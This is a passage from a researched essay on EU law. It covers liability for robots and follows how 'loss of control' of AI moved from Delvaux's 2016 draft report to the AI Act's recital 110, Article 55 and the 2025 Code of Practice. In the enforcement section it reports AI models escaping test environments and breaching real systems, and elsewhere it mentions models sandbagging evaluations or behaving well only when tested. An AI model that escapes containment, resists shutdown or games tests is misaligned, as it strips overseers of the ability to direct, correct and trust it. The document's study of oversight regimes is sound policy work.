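The directive covers only products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that a recent correction changed the date. Without the correction, neither law would have covered a robot that reached the market on 9 December, because the old directive continues to apply only to products from before that day. A household robot bought in 2025 remains under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2028, unless a substantial modification makes it count as a new product.

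Many governments are late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, published in June 2026, found that about one third of the member states had issued draft bills. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* also found progress lacking in many countries. The German government adopted a bill on 17 December 2025 that follows the directive closely. The *PLD implementation tracker*, which covers the early stages, describes the disclosure duties and the lighter burden of proof as particularly challenging for German law. In France, a member of parliament had asked the justice ministry when it would present a bill and was still waiting for an answer when the tracker appeared. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) updated their overview, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, in August 2026, less than four months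 before the deadline.

A delay could affect victims because a directive binds governments, and a person normally cannot rely on it against a private company until her country has written it into law. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot contradict a clear national rule. If the woman with the broken glasses lived in a country that still had the old €500 threshold, she might have to seek compensation from the state for its delay, which few people would do over €300.

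### The gap that remains

The new directive deals with much of what the Parliament complained about in 2017. A victim no longer has to find out which programmer or trainer caused a robot's behaviour, and a manufacturer that controls the software cannot escape liability just because the behaviour developed after the sale. Inside Privacy expects more claims, partly because the directive covers software and lets people recover for more kinds of damage, including psychological harm.

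But the manufacturer is still liable only if the product is defective. The Parliament had also worried about robots that learn unforeseeable behaviour and cause damage even though everyone behind them was careful. If a court finds that such a robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect, or accepts that nobody could have discovered the defect, the injured person has no claim under the directive and must rely on national law, which may require proof that the owner or operator was at fault. No general EU rule makes the operator of an autonomous robot strictly liable or requires the robot to be insured. Some countries impose strict liability for particular machines, especially cars.

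The new directive makes the Parliament's proposed compensation fund optional. Member states may use or create national schemes for victims who receive nothing because no one is liable or because the liable company is insolvent. Under the directive, these schemes should preferably not use public money.

The new directive does even less for the workshop owner in the earlier example. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, so he still cannot claim under it for his €800,000 of machinery. It also does not cover a machine that places an absurdly large order, because that is a question of contract law. Both cases still depend mainly on national law, as they did when the Parliament asked for common rules.

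## How loss of control returned to EU texts

In January 2017, the Legal Affairs Committee cut Delvaux's warning about human control and survival. The subject returned on 18 December 2018, when the Commission's expert group published the first draft of its ethics guidelines.

### Longer-term concerns in the draft guidelines

The draft's list of "critical concerns" ended with a short section on the distant future. In it, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence wrote that all existing AI worked only in particular domains and needed trained people to specify its targets. The group called long-term concerns "by their very nature speculative" and gave three examples: machines with subjective experiences, artificial moral agents, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that keeps improving itself without supervision.

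The experts explained in a footnote why such an AGI might stop doing what people want and escape control, which Delvaux's recital had not done. A system that can build a more powerful successor might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had put those values in carefully, because nothing guarantees that each generation passes its goals on unchanged. Even a small risk of change adds up over many generations. In an invented example where each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing the values on intact and nobody checks in between, the chance that the original values survive 20 generations is about 36 per cent.

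The experts argued in the draft that these risks deserved attention because the harm might be very high, even if the probability was very low. People reason the same way about nuclear accidents, but engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor failure from its parts and past faults. In another footnote, the experts conceded that nobody can compute the probability of a "black swan", a very rare event with a large impact. They could therefore justify some research into these risks, but could not show how much was justified.

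They called the section "highly controversial", wrote that they had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns, and asked the public for its views. The draft as a whole drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

### What the final version kept

The final guidelines of 8 April 2019 reduced the section to a few sentences. They say that long-term concerns are imaginable and should be assessed regularly. A footnote adds that some people count AGI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence among these concerns, while many others find them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta write in *No red lines* that the section "disappeared completely". This slightly exaggerates, since they quote the footnote themselves, but the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its alignment did disappear. The Legal Affairs Committee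 had treated Delvaux's warning similarly.

The section's main defender was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In *Should we fear* (2018), a collection from the Parliament's research service, he had already recommended that the EU ban all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or risks creating it. His reason was that people might copy a suffering system many times over. He conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios in the draft were very unlikely, but thought the group should not ignore them.

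The same article reports that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in the document. It quotes neither of them, so it is unclear whether they objected to the forecasts, to the lack of evidence or to the attention the subject would attract.

Metzinger criticised the text at a meeting in the Parliament on 19 March 2019, while the group was still finishing it. In his slides, Metzinger (2019) called it "short-sighted" and listed AGI and artificial consciousness among the unsolved issues. He pointed out that 23 of the 52 experts came from companies and only four were philosophers. Industry pressure may well explain another deletion he complained about, that of the "red lines". The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando to list uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and industry members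 then pressed for the term to be removed. But the two people who reportedly threatened to leave over the long-term passage were academics. In *Applied ethics* (2025), Metzinger blamed both "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" for the way the group had dismissed artificial consciousness.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had helped Metzinger draft passages for the final version of the guidelines, without success. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shares Metzinger's disappointment and quotes his verdict that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". Metzinger nevertheless wrote, in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, that the guidelines were the best text in the world on the subject.

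### A proposal without the subject

The Commission next published a White Paper on AI in February 2020. Two ethicists from the expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 contained nothing about superintelligence, AGI or machines that might resist being stopped. The closest provision was Article 14, which required human oversight only for high-risk systems.

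The omission arose because the Commission's proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It banned some uses, classed others as high-risk, required transparency for a few more and left the rest largely alone. A program that ranked job applicants was high-risk because its maker intended it for hiring. This method works badly for a model that can write software, answer legal questions and plan a journey, because such a model has no single purpose. It works even worse for loss of control, which depends on what a system can do and tends to do, regardless of its intended use.

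### Systemic risk and recital 110

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Parliament and the national governments were still working on the proposal, and forced them to deal with general-purpose models. It also changed the politics of AI's long-term danger. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted to the Parliament a statement by AI researchers and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When members debated Delvaux's report six years earlier, her reference to survival had already been removed.

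Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and it became law in 2024 with a new chapter on general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and can significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely.

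The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may include models below the threshold. The number of operations is a crude guide to danger, since better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing, but a company can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

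Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

Recital 110 gives examples of these risks, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and disinformation. Like Delvaux's recital I, it imposes no duty by itself. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks, and recital 110 helps a court or regulator decide what those are.

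### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Because Article 55 is only a few lines long, independent experts drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or show compliance by other means. Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, which deals with loss of control.

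That chapter defines loss of control as the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists causes including misalignment, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking. Every signatory whose model has systemic risk must examine loss of control, along with harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

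The definition does not require a model to be cleverer than people. A model that is worse than its operators at most tasks could still be hard to shut down if it had copied itself to computers they did not know about. Companies can already look for the behaviours listed in the Code, whereas Delvaux's warning depended on a forecast about intelligence that her critics could dismiss as science fiction.

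A company developing a model that will write and run software on its own, for example, must first adopt a framework that sets out how it will judge each risk, with measurable levels of danger. For loss of control, a lower level might be that the model can copy itself to another machine when researchers give it the password, and a higher level might be that it can get access by itself. At least one level must be beyond what the model can already do, so that the company decides how to react before the model reaches it.

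The company then tests the model at intervals during development and more fully before release. Testers have to guard against the model performing badly on purpose or behaving well only because it recognises a test. Outside evaluators normally also have to examine the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

If the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company must act, for example by adding safeguards and testing again, restricting who uses the model, or withholding it. If it goes ahead, it sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for finding the risk acceptable. It keeps monitoring the model after release. If the model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's systems, the company has five days to send a first report.

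The EESC had asked for leaps in AI's abilities to be monitored but set no threshold for action. The Code requires companies to set thresholds but lets each company choose its own. If a model obtains a password in 2 of 100 trials, one company may consider that tolerable and another may stop the project. A company about to lose its lead to a competitor has a reason to set lenient thresholds, and the AI Office has to notice if it does.

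The rules are also weak on models that never go on sale. Signatories must assess risks during development, earlier than Article 14 or the Parliament's Charter required. But the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, or to most models that companies use only internally. A developer can therefore argue that the rules do not yet cover its most advanced system.

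Some critics think lawmakers should not build on such scenarios. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that assuming a future AGI forces all other policy to adapt to it, when policy could itself promote or avoid AGI. It also argues that borrowing the rigour of mathematics hides how little anyone knows about the future. The second objection is a fair criticism of the 2018 draft, which referred to a low probability that nobody could compute. Neither objection applies very well to the Code's definition, because a company can test whether people can shut its model down without assuming that AGI will ever exist.

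### The first months of enforcement

Providers of new general-purpose models have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission named loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

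Later that month the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests dealt with safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

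By then the danger had become less hypothetical. In July an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests, because someone had mistakenly left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)). These containment failures fell well short of what Delvaux had feared, since the companies still ran the computers the models depended on. But a model that acts outside the limits its makers set is an early form of the problem in recital 110.

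etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the news site Heise, presents the requests for information as a response to such incidents. That can be true only of the questions about safety, as the others concerned training data and copyright. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier addressed the incidents directly. He said it was high time for providers to get their advanced models "under control", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

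A recall works best for a model that runs on its provider's own servers, because the provider can cut off European users at once. It cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, and it does not oblige a laboratory in California to stop using the model internally. The limit on internal use is serious because the July incidents happened during testing. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but its authority over models a company does not plan to release is much less certain.

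The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, so that it does not have to rely on what companies tell it. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a panel of 60 independent experts supports the enforcers. Under the Act, the panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. People who work for or with a provider can report problems anonymously, which matters more for loss of control than for most other risks because employees are likely to see the first signs. The ordinary complaints form does not cover the duties in Article 55. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

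### From a few decades to the present

| Text | Danger described | When | Who has to act | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft report, recital I (2016) | AI more intelligent than people challenges human control and perhaps survival | "within the space of a few decades" | Nobody in particular | None |
| Draft guidelines (2018) | Self-improving AGI loses its alignment with human values | The very distant future | Researchers and those who fund them | None |
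| Final guidelines (2019) | Unspecified long-term concerns, with examples in a footnote | No date | Nobody in particular | Voluntary |
| AI Act, recital 110 and Article 55 (2024) | Problems of control and alignment with human intent | No date, duties since August 2025 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Article 55 binds, the recital helps to interpret it |
| Code of Practice (2025) | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | During development and use | Companies that sign | Voluntary, but a way to comply with Article 55 |

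The AI Act has more legal force than the earlier texts but describes a smaller danger. Delvaux wrote about the survival of the species, whereas the largest event in recital 110 of the Act is a chain reaction that affects "up to an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community. In 2017 the Parliament said AI could surpass human intellect in the long term and asked for a law suited to the next 10 to 15 years, but providers had to start managing problems of control after eight and a half years.

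This sequence does not show that Delvaux's draft influenced the later texts. The 2018 draft guidelines cite a Parliament resolution on autonomous weapons immediately before the section on longer-term concerns, but the footnote on self-improving AGI cites no source. Recital 110 attributes its list to "international approaches", and its wording confirms this. The phrase about control and human intent comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The passage on models that copy themselves comes from a code of conduct that the G7 countries published two days before the summit. Von der Leyen quoted researchers and company heads. When enforcement began, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that Europe had "anticipated this development" and credited the AI Act. None of these texts or officials cited the 2016 draft or the 2017 resolution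 as a source for the idea. It is more likely that Delvaux and the later drafters all drew on the same public argument among AI researchers and philosophers.

Marietje Schaake worked on both the first text and the last. In 2016 she asked the Legal Affairs Committee to delete recital I, and she later chaired the group of experts that drafted the Code's rules on how companies should govern these risks internally.
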